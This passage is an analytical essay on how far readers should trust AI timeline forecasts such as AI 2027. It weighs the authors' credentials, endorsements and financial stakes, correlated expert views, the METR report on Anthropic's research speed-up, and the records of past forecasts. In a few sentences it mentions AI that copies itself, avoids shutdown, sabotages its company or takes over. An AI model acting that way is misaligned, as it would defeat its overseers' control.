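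The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. For eight weeks they read each other's arguments, talked to outside experts and looked for the sources of their disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

By the end, both groups understood the other side's case, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain much of their remaining disagreement. They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. The best candidate was a finding by independent testers that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected that learning whether testers had found this would close only about 5% of the gap.

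The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The worried group gave a median probability of 40% to a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such harm, and the sceptics thought powerful AI would arrive slowly enough for people to respond.

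## What credentials and endorsements add

Most readers of *AI 2027* spend an evening on it, not the eight weeks those forecasters had, so they rely heavily on who wrote it and who recommends it. Kokotajlo and colleagues say on their front page that "experience at OpenAI, and previous forecasting successes" informed the scenario. They also mention that Eli Lifland ranks first on a forecasting leaderboard and quote a recommendation from Yoshua Bengio. Journalists often add that Kokotajlo risked a fortune to be able to criticise OpenAI. Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, has staked almost everything he owns on the future he described in *Situational Awareness*.

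All this is good evidence that the authors are sincere and know the field. It is much weaker evidence for their dates.

### Working at OpenAI

People inside an AI company see new models before the public does, and they know what their colleagues expect. *Industriemagazin*, an Austrian business magazine, wrote that Kokotajlo's warnings carry special weight because he knows the industry from the inside. That experience is a good reason to listen to him on how an AI company might behave if it suspected its best model of sabotage.

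Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI is a weaker reason to accept his dates. He worked there on governance and scenario planning, not on building models, and left about a year before *AI 2027* came out. According to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024), confidentiality agreements still bind him, so readers can't check any confidential information he learned there. He is also the only one of the five authors whose biography on the *AI 2027* site includes a job at a leading AI company.

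People who expect AGI soon are more likely to apply to a company trying to build it, and they then work with others who expect it too. An employee who resigns over safety has rejected the company's attitude to risk, but may still share its view of how fast the technology is moving.

### What experts can forecast

In 1980 J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, reviewed studies of expert forecasts in fields such as finance and psychology. He concluded that expertise beyond a basic level hardly improved people's forecasts of change, and advised readers to hire the cheapest expert they could find. To explain why people pay for greater expertise, he proposed a "seer-sucker theory", which holds that suckers will pay for seers no matter how much evidence there is that seers don't exist. He thought expertise was more useful for judging the present, and a former OpenAI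 employee has the clearest advantage there.

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* supported much of this with better data. He collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. Specialists did little better than experts from other fields who followed the news, and simple rules that extended past trends beat both. More famous experts tended to be less accurate. Tetlock thought journalists preferred confident "hedgehogs", who have one big theory, to the more accurate "foxes". Fame is therefore a poor reason to believe a forecast, although this doesn't mean that forecasters get worse when they become famous.

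Forecasting tournaments have since shown that some people forecast better than others. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament on world events, and most of the questions were settled within a year. Tetlock's team picked out the top 2% of its volunteers after the first year and called them superforecasters. They stayed well ahead in later years, which they could not have done by luck.

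Lifland's ranking on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public platform for questions about technology and world affairs, is evidence of this kind of skill. AI Futures Project now lists him as second on the platform's all-time leaderboard. That is still an outstanding record and a good reason to take his forecasts for the next year seriously.

Nobody can build a similar record on forecasts for decades ahead, because it takes too long to learn the outcomes. The best evidence is a 2023 paper in which Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. So expertise can improve long-range forecasts on only some subjects, and nobody knows yet whether AI is one of them.

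The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the short-term questions from its 2022 tournament on human extinction. Participants' accuracy on those questions was almost unrelated to how worried they were about extinction. Good short-term forecasters disagree about the long-term risk as much as everyone else, so they can't settle the argument about it.

Lifland's ranking is also weak evidence against the date in the title of *AI 2027*. His median forecast for the arrival of the superhuman coder was 2030, three years later than in the story, so readers who trust him because of his ranking should give more weight to 2030.

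Kokotajlo's main credential as a forecaster is his 2021 post. A single successful prediction can be misleading. In a 2010 study of economists' forecasts in a *Wall Street Journal* survey, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found that economists who had correctly predicted extreme outcomes had worse records overall, since anyone who often makes extreme predictions will sometimes be right. Kokotajlo's post is better evidence than a single success because it contained many claims about several years. If a hundred people had published similar histories in 2021, a few would have done well by luck, but hardly anyone else published one, so luck is a less likely explanation for his success.

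### Bengio's recommendation

Bengio's endorsement on the front page of *AI 2027* is more limited than it looks. He highly recommends reading it because "this type of content can help notice important questions" and illustrate what emerging risks might lead to, but he also says that nobody has a crystal ball. He doesn't endorse a date or say how likely either ending is, so he could have written this even if he thought a takeover by 2030 was very unlikely.

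Readers could easily miss this when they see a Turing Award winner's name beside a story that gives dates for its events. AI Futures Project also thanks Bengio among the people who gave feedback on the text.

Yoshua Bengio's support is less informative because he was already worried about AI. He has warned that machines with goals of their own could threaten humanity's existence within a decade, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million to build AI that is safe by design.

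An endorsement is stronger evidence if the endorser would have refused to give it to an unsound scenario. Suppose a reader gives a scenario a 50% chance of being sound. A researcher who already fears AI might recommend 90% of sound scenarios about its dangers and 60% of unsound ones. His recommendation should raise the reader's estimate to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. A sceptic might recommend only 30% of the sound ones and 3% of the unsound ones. Her recommendation should raise it to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.03), or about 91%. By this reasoning, even brief praise from Narayanan for the dates would have been much stronger evidence than Bengio's recommendation.

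### Money given up

When Kokotajlo resigned in 2024, OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign an agreement. Kelsey Piper of Vox, who had seen it, said in a description quoted by Futurism that it barred them for life from criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had already earned.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. TIME put the equity at about $2 million, and he thought it was at least 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox published its story, OpenAI told former employees it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). So Kokotajlo probably didn't lose the money, but he could not have known that when he refused.

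Someone who was only pretending to worry about OpenAI would have signed and kept quiet. His refusal is strong evidence that he is honest and cared about being able to speak, but it helps very little in predicting when AI will automate research. People also make sacrifices for false predictions. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements warning that Judgement Day would come on 21 May 2011.

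If Kokotajlo still has his OpenAI equity, he has a financial interest in the company's success. His forecasts of rapid progress could serve that interest, but the slowdown he proposes would damage it.

His organisation has interests too. It gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large donor not named on its team page. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long worried about AI, has supplied most of that fund's money and was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. When *AI 2027* launched, the project's chief operating officer, Jonas Vollmer, was also helping to manage Macroscopic Ventures, an AI venture fund and charitable foundation. An organisation that warns about AI would find it harder to raise money if it decided that the danger was remote, though none of this shows that anyone adjusted a forecast.

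### Money staked

Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund in 2024 and named it after his essays. A spokesperson said he had almost all of his net worth in it (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*). His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, saw the fund as a way to show conviction and gain a credible voice in finance. Some of his former colleagues at OpenAI thought he was repackaging hype as a pitch to investors.

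Both could be right. Investing his own money shows that Aschenbrenner believes the forecast, but it also gives him a reason to persuade other people, because the shares his fund holds rise when more investors agree with him. He also earns money by managing other people's investments, which he might not have attracted without the essays. A former strategist in effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner's talk of a race to AGI becomes self-fulfilling, and that a fund of this size provides a meaningful amount of capital for it.

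The returns of Aschenbrenner's fund first made him look prescient, then reckless. It gained 439% in the first half of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. He had bet on companies that make memory chips or run data centres, mostly with borrowed money. In late July, memory-chip shares fell by about 30%. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that banks demanded more collateral, which forced him to sell shares and pushed prices down further. The hedge fund Citadel then bought most of his listed shares at more than 10% below their market price. The fund lost 67% in a month and shrank from a peak of $45 billion to about $10 billion.

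Borrowing explains why the losses were so severe. If a fund has $1 of its investors' money and borrows $3, it can buy $4 of shares. A 25% fall then costs it $1, which is everything the investors put in. The fund would be ruined even if the shares doubled the following year.

After the crash, the fund was still up about 80% for the year. Each dollar invested at the start of January had grown to $5.39 by the end of June, and a 67% loss reduced that to about $1.78. But someone who invested at the end of June had lost two-thirds of their money, and Aschenbrenner was asking for new capital only days before the crash.

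The Decoder pointed out that the building boom Aschenbrenner had predicted was happening. He made a similar defence in a letter to investors dated 24 November, blaming the borrowing instead of his view of AI, according to the German investment article *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*. By the end of September he had already bought back into AI. A regulatory filing listed nine positions worth about $1.58 billion, Singh reports in *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*.

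The crash doesn't refute his forecast of AGI, and the earlier gains were only weak evidence for it. Memory chips can sell well because companies *expect* AGI or because ordinary chatbots are popular, and a fund that bet on chips would have made money in either case.

His conflict of interest has also grown. The fund kept a large stake in Anthropic, and at the time of the crash he was days away from marrying Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. These ties are a reason for caution when he says that AI is moving fast or that America must win, since both claims could help Anthropic raise money. Some of his supporters' praise warrants similar caution. Graham Duncan, a veteran investor, told Goldman that the fund reminded him of those who foresaw the subprime collapse, but he advises the fund and has his own money in it.

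### What audiences respond to

Credentials make messages more persuasive, at least for a while. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles with different names attached. One article, on whether nuclear-powered submarines were feasible, was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. When the source was trustworthy, a net 23% of students moved towards the article's view, compared with 7% when it was not. The gap had closed four weeks later, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with the source.

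People rely on credentials more when an issue seems remote. In 1981 Richard Petty and colleagues asked students to consider a proposal for a compulsory final exam. Students who heard that it might begin the following year responded mainly to the quality of the arguments. Those who heard that it was ten years away were influenced more by whether the proposal came from a national education commission or a high-school class. People who see superintelligence as a distant problem could similarly pay more attention to Bengio's name than to the timelines supplement.

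Audiences also find people more persuasive when they act on their own advice. In 2018 Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues studied volunteers who promoted solar panels in 58 Connecticut towns. Volunteers who had installed panels through the programme themselves recruited about 63% more households than those who had not. This suggests that the stories about Kokotajlo's equity and Aschenbrenner's savings make their forecasts more persuasive, although neither story is much evidence that the forecast dates are right.

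Confidence has a similar effect. Paul Price and Eric Stone (2004) asked people to compare two imaginary financial advisers who estimated the chances that various shares would rise. People tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities than his results justified, and to think he knew more. Price and Stone called this the confidence heuristic. It is often a sensible rule, because people who know more are usually more confident, but it also gives an advantage to anyone who exaggerates their confidence.

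Exact numbers can make writers seem confident even if they never claim to be. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues (2014) found that people took precise estimates as a sign of confidence and were more willing to follow advice from those who gave them. *AI 2027* is full of exact numbers. Its notes call many of them uncertain, but someone who reads only the story could think the authors were sure of them.

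Forecasters do not have to hide their doubts. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies with 4,806 people, who mostly predicted sports results after receiving advice. People thought better of advisers who sounded confident than of those who said they were "not sure", but they did not mark advisers down for giving a range or a probability. When they had to choose between two advisers, they tended to choose the one whose advice was uncertain.

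Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found something similar for facts about the present, such as unemployment figures. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while saying only that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more.

On this evidence, the *AI 2027* team could have printed its members' medians and ranges beside the title in April 2025 without losing much of the public's trust. It might have received less attention, because Tetlock's result on fame suggests that producers and editors prefer bold forecasters, even if audiences would be content with careful ones.

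None of the experiments on AI warnings in the previous section changed the messenger while keeping the words the same. Researchers could easily test this by giving people the same passage from the race ending and attributing it to a former OpenAI employee, a novelist or a current employee of an AI company. They could also tell half of those given the former employee's version that he had risked $2 million to speak. If knowing this raised readers' estimates of a takeover by 2030 as well as their trust in his honesty, they would be treating his sincerity as evidence that the forecast was accurate.

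### Ten experts and one source

Experts who agree may all have relied on the same source, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that several leading voices on AI risk had become much more alarmed within a few weeks. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is married to Christiano, thought some evidence, read naively, pointed to extreme superintelligence within a year.

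The most influential new evidence was a METR report of 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders who repeat the finding can't confirm it.

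Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to the claim that AI has doubled the speed of AI research. She then hears ten experts say that it has. Each expert would say this with a probability of 70% if the claim were true and 30% if it were false, so one expert's agreement multiplies the odds by 7/3. If the ten reached their views independently, the reader should multiply her odds by 7/3 ten times:

(0.2/0.8) × (7/3)¹⁰ ≈ 1,200, or a probability of about 99.9%.

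But if all ten are repeating one report that is no more reliable than a single expert, she should multiply only once:

(0.2/0.8) × (7/3) ≈ 0.58, or a probability of about 37%.

Real experts are usually somewhere in between. They read the same reports but also think for themselves, so their errors are partly correlated. If *n* experts are equally good and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, their average estimate is as accurate as that of

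n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. A hundred are worth 1.98. Two experts with nothing in common would be slightly better than the hundred.

The reviewers of *AI 2027* probably make correlated errors too. The project thanks nearly 80 people by name, including Cotra, Joseph Carlsmith, Ryan Greenblatt and others who have discussed AI risk with each other for years. Carl Shulman, another reviewer, is research director of Aschenbrenner's fund. Tolga Bilge both reviewed the text and was one of the outside forecasters from FutureSearch. Zvi Mowshowitz, another reviewer, may help judge Kulveit's bet against the scenario.

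These overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and reviewers can find mistakes even if they share the team's outlook. The team also asked for feedback from people who disagreed with it, including Marcus and Steve Newman, so a listed reviewer need not accept the result. The "feedback from over 100 people" is evidence that many people looked for mistakes, but not that they each arrived at 2027 independently.

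The same problem is more serious for METR, because governments and journalists treat it as a check on AI companies. It takes no money from them, but it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to their employees. One author of the Anthropic report received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR says it would now require someone in that position to withdraw. METR also needs Anthropic's permission to see anything, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if nobody asks it to soften a finding.

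OpenAI soon published richer data on its own models and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. The two companies may differ, and OpenAI was assessing itself. Still, readers learned more from its data than they could have from ten more comments on METR's report. Independent auditors with a legal right to see what Anthropic removed would help even more, but for now each company decides who gets access.

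## How accurate the forecasts have been

Readers without inside knowledge of Anthropic can still compare forecasts with what happened. This is easy for a single question with a probability, but much harder for a scenario with hundreds of claims and few probabilities, where the grade depends partly on how the judge counts the claims.

### How to score a story

One way to judge a forecast is to mark each claim right, partly right or wrong. This is simple, but it treats a near miss as a failure and rewards safe claims. A 2021 prediction that Nvidia would still be selling chips in 2025 would get full marks despite being uninformative. A fair assessment also compares the forecast with a simple baseline, such as extending every trend in a straight line.

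Forecasts can also be scored by pace. If a scenario predicts that AI will reach a certain test score in ten months and it takes fifteen, progress has run at 10/15, or 67%, of the predicted pace. This method gives credit for predictions that come true late, which is useful to anyone who mainly wants to know how far to move the dates. It doesn't work for events such as a mutiny or a treaty, which may never happen.

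If the forecaster gave probabilities, the judge can add up the squared gaps between those probabilities and the outcomes, as with the OECD's four paths. Over many forecasts, the judge can also check calibration, which is whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Ten forecasts are too few to check calibration. A calibrated forecaster who gives ten separate claims a 70% chance each still has a 15% chance of getting five or fewer right. A worse forecaster, whose 70% claims come true only half the time, has a 17% chance of getting seven or more right.

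One scenario is an even weaker test of calibration, because its claims tend to be right or wrong together. If investors put more money into AI than the scenario assumes, then revenue, data centres and test scores will probably all exceed its forecasts. By the formula used above for correlated experts, 100 claims with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Even a close match with *AI 2027* would be a single outcome, which could not establish that events *AI 2027* gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time.

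### The 2021 post

Kokotajlo put no probabilities on the events in *What 2026 looks like*, so judges have had to grade it claim by claim. In a February 2025 LessWrong post, Jonny Spicer graded the claims about 2022 to 2024 and judged more than half of them completely correct. This surprised him, since Kokotajlo had offered them as only one way things might go. Spicer also had an OpenAI model grade the claims, but found its grading much worse than his own.

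Kokotajlo's most impressive correct forecast was that by 2024 the largest training run would have used about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra, one of the largest models of the period, used about that many. Kokotajlo also foresaw American controls on chip exports to China, which began in October 2022. He expected developers to build language models into larger systems and train the combined systems by trial and error, which is roughly how companies made the agents of 2025.

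In "What 2026 Looks Like", Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that AI would play Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025. Progress was faster than he expected. Meta's Cicero came close in November 2022, when it ranked in the top tenth of regular players in an online league. He was wrong that hype would fade in 2024, a year in which Nvidia's market value more than doubled. He also predicted that the internet would split into territories with their own censorship and propaganda, which has not happened except in countries such as China that already had both.

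The Diplomacy claim was either wrong or right but late, depending on how strictly it is judged. Either way, the record is very good for a post written before ChatGPT. But the post was extending existing trends, and it ends before any intelligence explosion. Its record is therefore a good reason to take the 2025 and 2026 chapters of *AI 2027* seriously, but a much weaker reason to believe the story from 2027 onward.

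### The first year of AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. They later added a note that a preliminary analysis of the data available by July 2026 put the figure for quantitative progress at about 75%.

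| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | The best score was 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | A curve to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on the curve |
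| AI's speed-up of AI research | Rising through 2025 | By the end of 2025, about where the team had first thought it began |

The scenario was most clearly wrong about the coding benchmark, where it predicted a 13-point rise by the middle of the year and the score rose 2.5 points. Progress on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks, was also slower than forecast. The team predicted a score of 65% by mid-2025, and Anthropic reported 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, on a corrected version of the test.

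OpenAI earned slightly more revenue than the scenario predicted, but its valuation took about six months to climb from $300 billion to $500 billion, rather than the predicted two months or so. Revenue is probably the better guide to whether AI is useful, because a valuation also depends on what investors expect in the future.

The grade for the time horizon depends on which forecast is treated as the team's. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original timelines model, counting only runs fast enough to match the story, but only 0.66 times as fast as the mistaken curve on the team's graph. This measure has also become harder to use. The newsletter Understanding AI explained that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

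The speed-up of AI research matters most to the story, but nobody can measure it directly, so its grade compares one set of the team's estimates with another. It came out behind the story's pace mainly because the team lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers in early 2025.

### Which average to use

Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped their predictions by category before averaging them, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead, which they consider a worse guide, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The July figure of 75% is separate and came from newer data.

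An invented example shows how the gap arises. Suppose a scenario makes four claims about computing power that are exactly on pace and one claim about a benchmark that is at 40% of the predicted pace. Averaging the two categories gives 70%. Averaging the five claims gives 88%, because computing power counts four times, and the median claim is at 100%. The team's choice to group claims is reasonable because it stops a subject from dominating just because the scenario says a lot about it, and it also gives the less flattering result.

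The takeoff dates depend on which estimate of the pace is used. In the scenario, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence happens in 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that becomes 32 to 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would run from May 2027 to July 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave an adjusted range of mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

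Forecasters who grade themselves have even more freedom when their predictions are in words. *AI 2027* describes coding agents in 2025 that take instructions through Slack and Teams and make large changes to code on their own. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that people were using agents more autonomously, but not especially often through Slack or Teams, and judged the prediction right in spirit. An outside judge could easily have marked half of it wrong. The team published a spreadsheet of its quantitative predictions and their outcomes, so anyone who disagrees can redo the calculations. A better safeguard is to name judges before the results are in, as in Kulveit's bet.

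### Anthropic's doubling

In November 2026, the scenario's forecast of faster AI research went from one of its least accurate to possibly its most accurate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks had doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3x or 3x.

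The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. After October 2025, Anthropic's score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR's best guess was that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

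Some of the supporting evidence is weak. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's. Anthropic had earlier published a 1.7-fold speed-up. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

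METR listed reasons it might be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast, and the index favours tasks with answers a computer can check. But some growth rates had risen again very recently, and the index had sometimes understated how much models improved in practice. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that members of METR's team disagreed, and outsiders can't judge who was right because of Anthropic's redactions.

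Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within a week in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Taking 80% of the increase gives about the same result (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). In the scenario, AI doesn't provide that much help until about five months later. They stress that this speed-up is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, since progress also depends on computing power, which faster workers don't supply.

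Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model, the one using Kokotajlo's estimates, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. If METR is right, the team had been overconfident that progress would be slower, even though critics accuse it of exaggerating.

However, anyone who really believed the 4% should have doubted METR as well. Suppose METR would publish a finding like this 70% of the time if the speed-up were that large and 10% of the time if it were not. The probability of a 1.7-fold speed-up would then rise from 4% to

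(0.04 × 0.7)/(0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 23%.

Lifland and colleagues changed their views much more than this. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they name METR's report as the biggest reason. Such a large change makes sense if they trusted the model far less than its precise output suggested, but then the 4% was a poor guide to how surprised they should have been.

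The "five months ahead" reading also depends on METR's central estimate. At the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.24. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz thought people should have seen the result coming, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5. In a later post, he agreed that forecasts should move earlier, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

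### OpenAI's data

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November, suggests a smaller speed-up. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the same index. Epoch AI estimated that the whole field had improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate was therefore 17% faster, compared with the 90% METR found at Anthropic.

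The two comparisons are less alike than they seem. Epoch AI's period includes most of OpenAI's, so any recent speed-up raises both figures and shrinks the gap between them. The 14 points also come after an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of that acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic had also been catching up with its rivals, so part of its gain could come from adopting methods they already had.

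OpenAI also reported that its agents' estimated success rate on real research work rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise could reflect their choices as well as better models.

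More work by agents does not necessarily mean faster science, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also points out. The median researcher's use of agents cost $2,400 a day in October at list prices, up 62% in a month, yet researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. But some who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones.

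OpenAI has since released data that fit an acceleration better. They show how badly its models, before any further training, predict unseen text. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal by GPT-6.2. He takes this as a sign that progress is speeding up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI took the measurements produced the shape of the graph, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

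### Tasks in the real world

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the data from OpenAI and similar data from Google to argue that the famous graphs are badly misleading. He estimates that agents succeed at least 80% of the time on real research tasks up to about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for vague instructions and faulty tools. He calculates that *AI 2027* overestimated this length more than a hundredfold.

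The 16-minute and 46% figures describe the same company's agents, which can complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time and tasks that take close to a morning about half the time. The 16-minute figure matters more to a manager who has to trust the result without checking it, and the 46% matters more when the manager can run ten attempts and quickly pick out a good one.

Naam's hundredfold gap is not quite a fair measure of *AI 2027*'s accuracy. The scenario's curve was for tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and have a clear right answer, while the people at OpenAI and Google were working on messy problems they already knew well. An expert can do a task in her own field up to ten times faster than the skilled outsider whose time METR measures, so the same task counts as shorter when an expert is timed. Kokotajlo and colleagues mentioned this difference, as Naam acknowledges. His criticism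 applies better to readers who took the curve as a forecast of what AI would do in an ordinary office.

Naam's evidence on growth is more of a problem for the scenario. If the hundredfold gap stayed the same size, it would mean a delay of only about two and a half years, since a hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings at 4.5 months each. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-task horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or METR's trend implied. If that continued, progress on real work would not match the predicted trends even after a delay. Four months at one company is very little data, though, particularly if researchers were giving agents harder tasks as the agents improved.

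Naam and METR could both be right, because AI could speed up research a lot by doing thousands of short tasks under supervision, even if it can rarely be trusted with a long one. METR was told that people at Anthropic mostly use AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous work still contributes little. Naam cites a different explanation from economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, less of it would be due to AI.

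### Cautious forecasters

Forecasters with no incentive to tell a dramatic story have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of AI's score on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%.

The Forecasting Research Institute found the same in its 2022 tournament. Participants forecast the best AI scores on three tests by mid-2025, and the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then. On average, AI experts gave the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. In 2026, the institute reported that its current panel still seemed to be substantially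 underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results.

Cautious forecasts of this kind can be as overconfident as alarmist ones. Under the squared-gap rule, where 2 is the worst possible score on a yes-or-no question, giving 2.3% to something that happens scores 1.91, and giving 95% to something that doesn't happen scores 1.81. A forecaster who had no idea and said 50% would have scored 0.5 in both cases.

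These were only a few questions, nearly all about test scores, so one unexpected burst of progress could explain most of the misses. That makes them poor evidence about the superforecasters' calibration in general, but they show that caution and an outstanding record on world events were not enough to forecast AI progress accurately.

Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their own forecasts for 2025 with those from a survey, whose respondents overestimated benchmark results and underestimated AI companies' revenue. The respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. They expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half of what they did.

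### What the sceptics predicted

Gary Marcus has also made predictions for specific years, and some were good. He predicted that in 2024 several companies would match GPT-4 but none would make a huge leap beyond it, that there would be a price war, and that there would be no reliable way to stop models from making things up. All of that was broadly right. For 2025, he predicted that companies would endlessly hype AI agents that remained unreliable outside narrow uses.

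The scenario made almost the same prediction, describing agents in 2025 as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. Both sides can therefore claim to have been right, so this prediction gives readers no reason to prefer either. They disagreed about what would come next, and Marcus's view that systems like Agent-1 would remain demonstrations for years soon looked doubtful. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. Customers were clearly getting more than a demonstration, even if the product still made mistakes.

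Marcus's best-known claim is harder to grade. His essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" came out in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. The title now looks wrong, but Marcus still defends the essay's main point, that deep learning systems are unreliable, and the essay set no date or test that would settle the matter. Kokotajlo and colleagues complained about this kind of vagueness.

After ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams, the economist Bryan Caplan bet in January 2023 that no AI would earn As on five out of six of them before 2029. GPT-4 got an A less than three months later.

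Narayanan and Kapoor's view is hard to test, unlike Caplan's. Slow AI progress in 2027 would fit their view but also many others, and fast progress might show only that a laboratory had moved quickly. Test scores and revenue from 2025 are little evidence of how soon the rest of the economy will follow.

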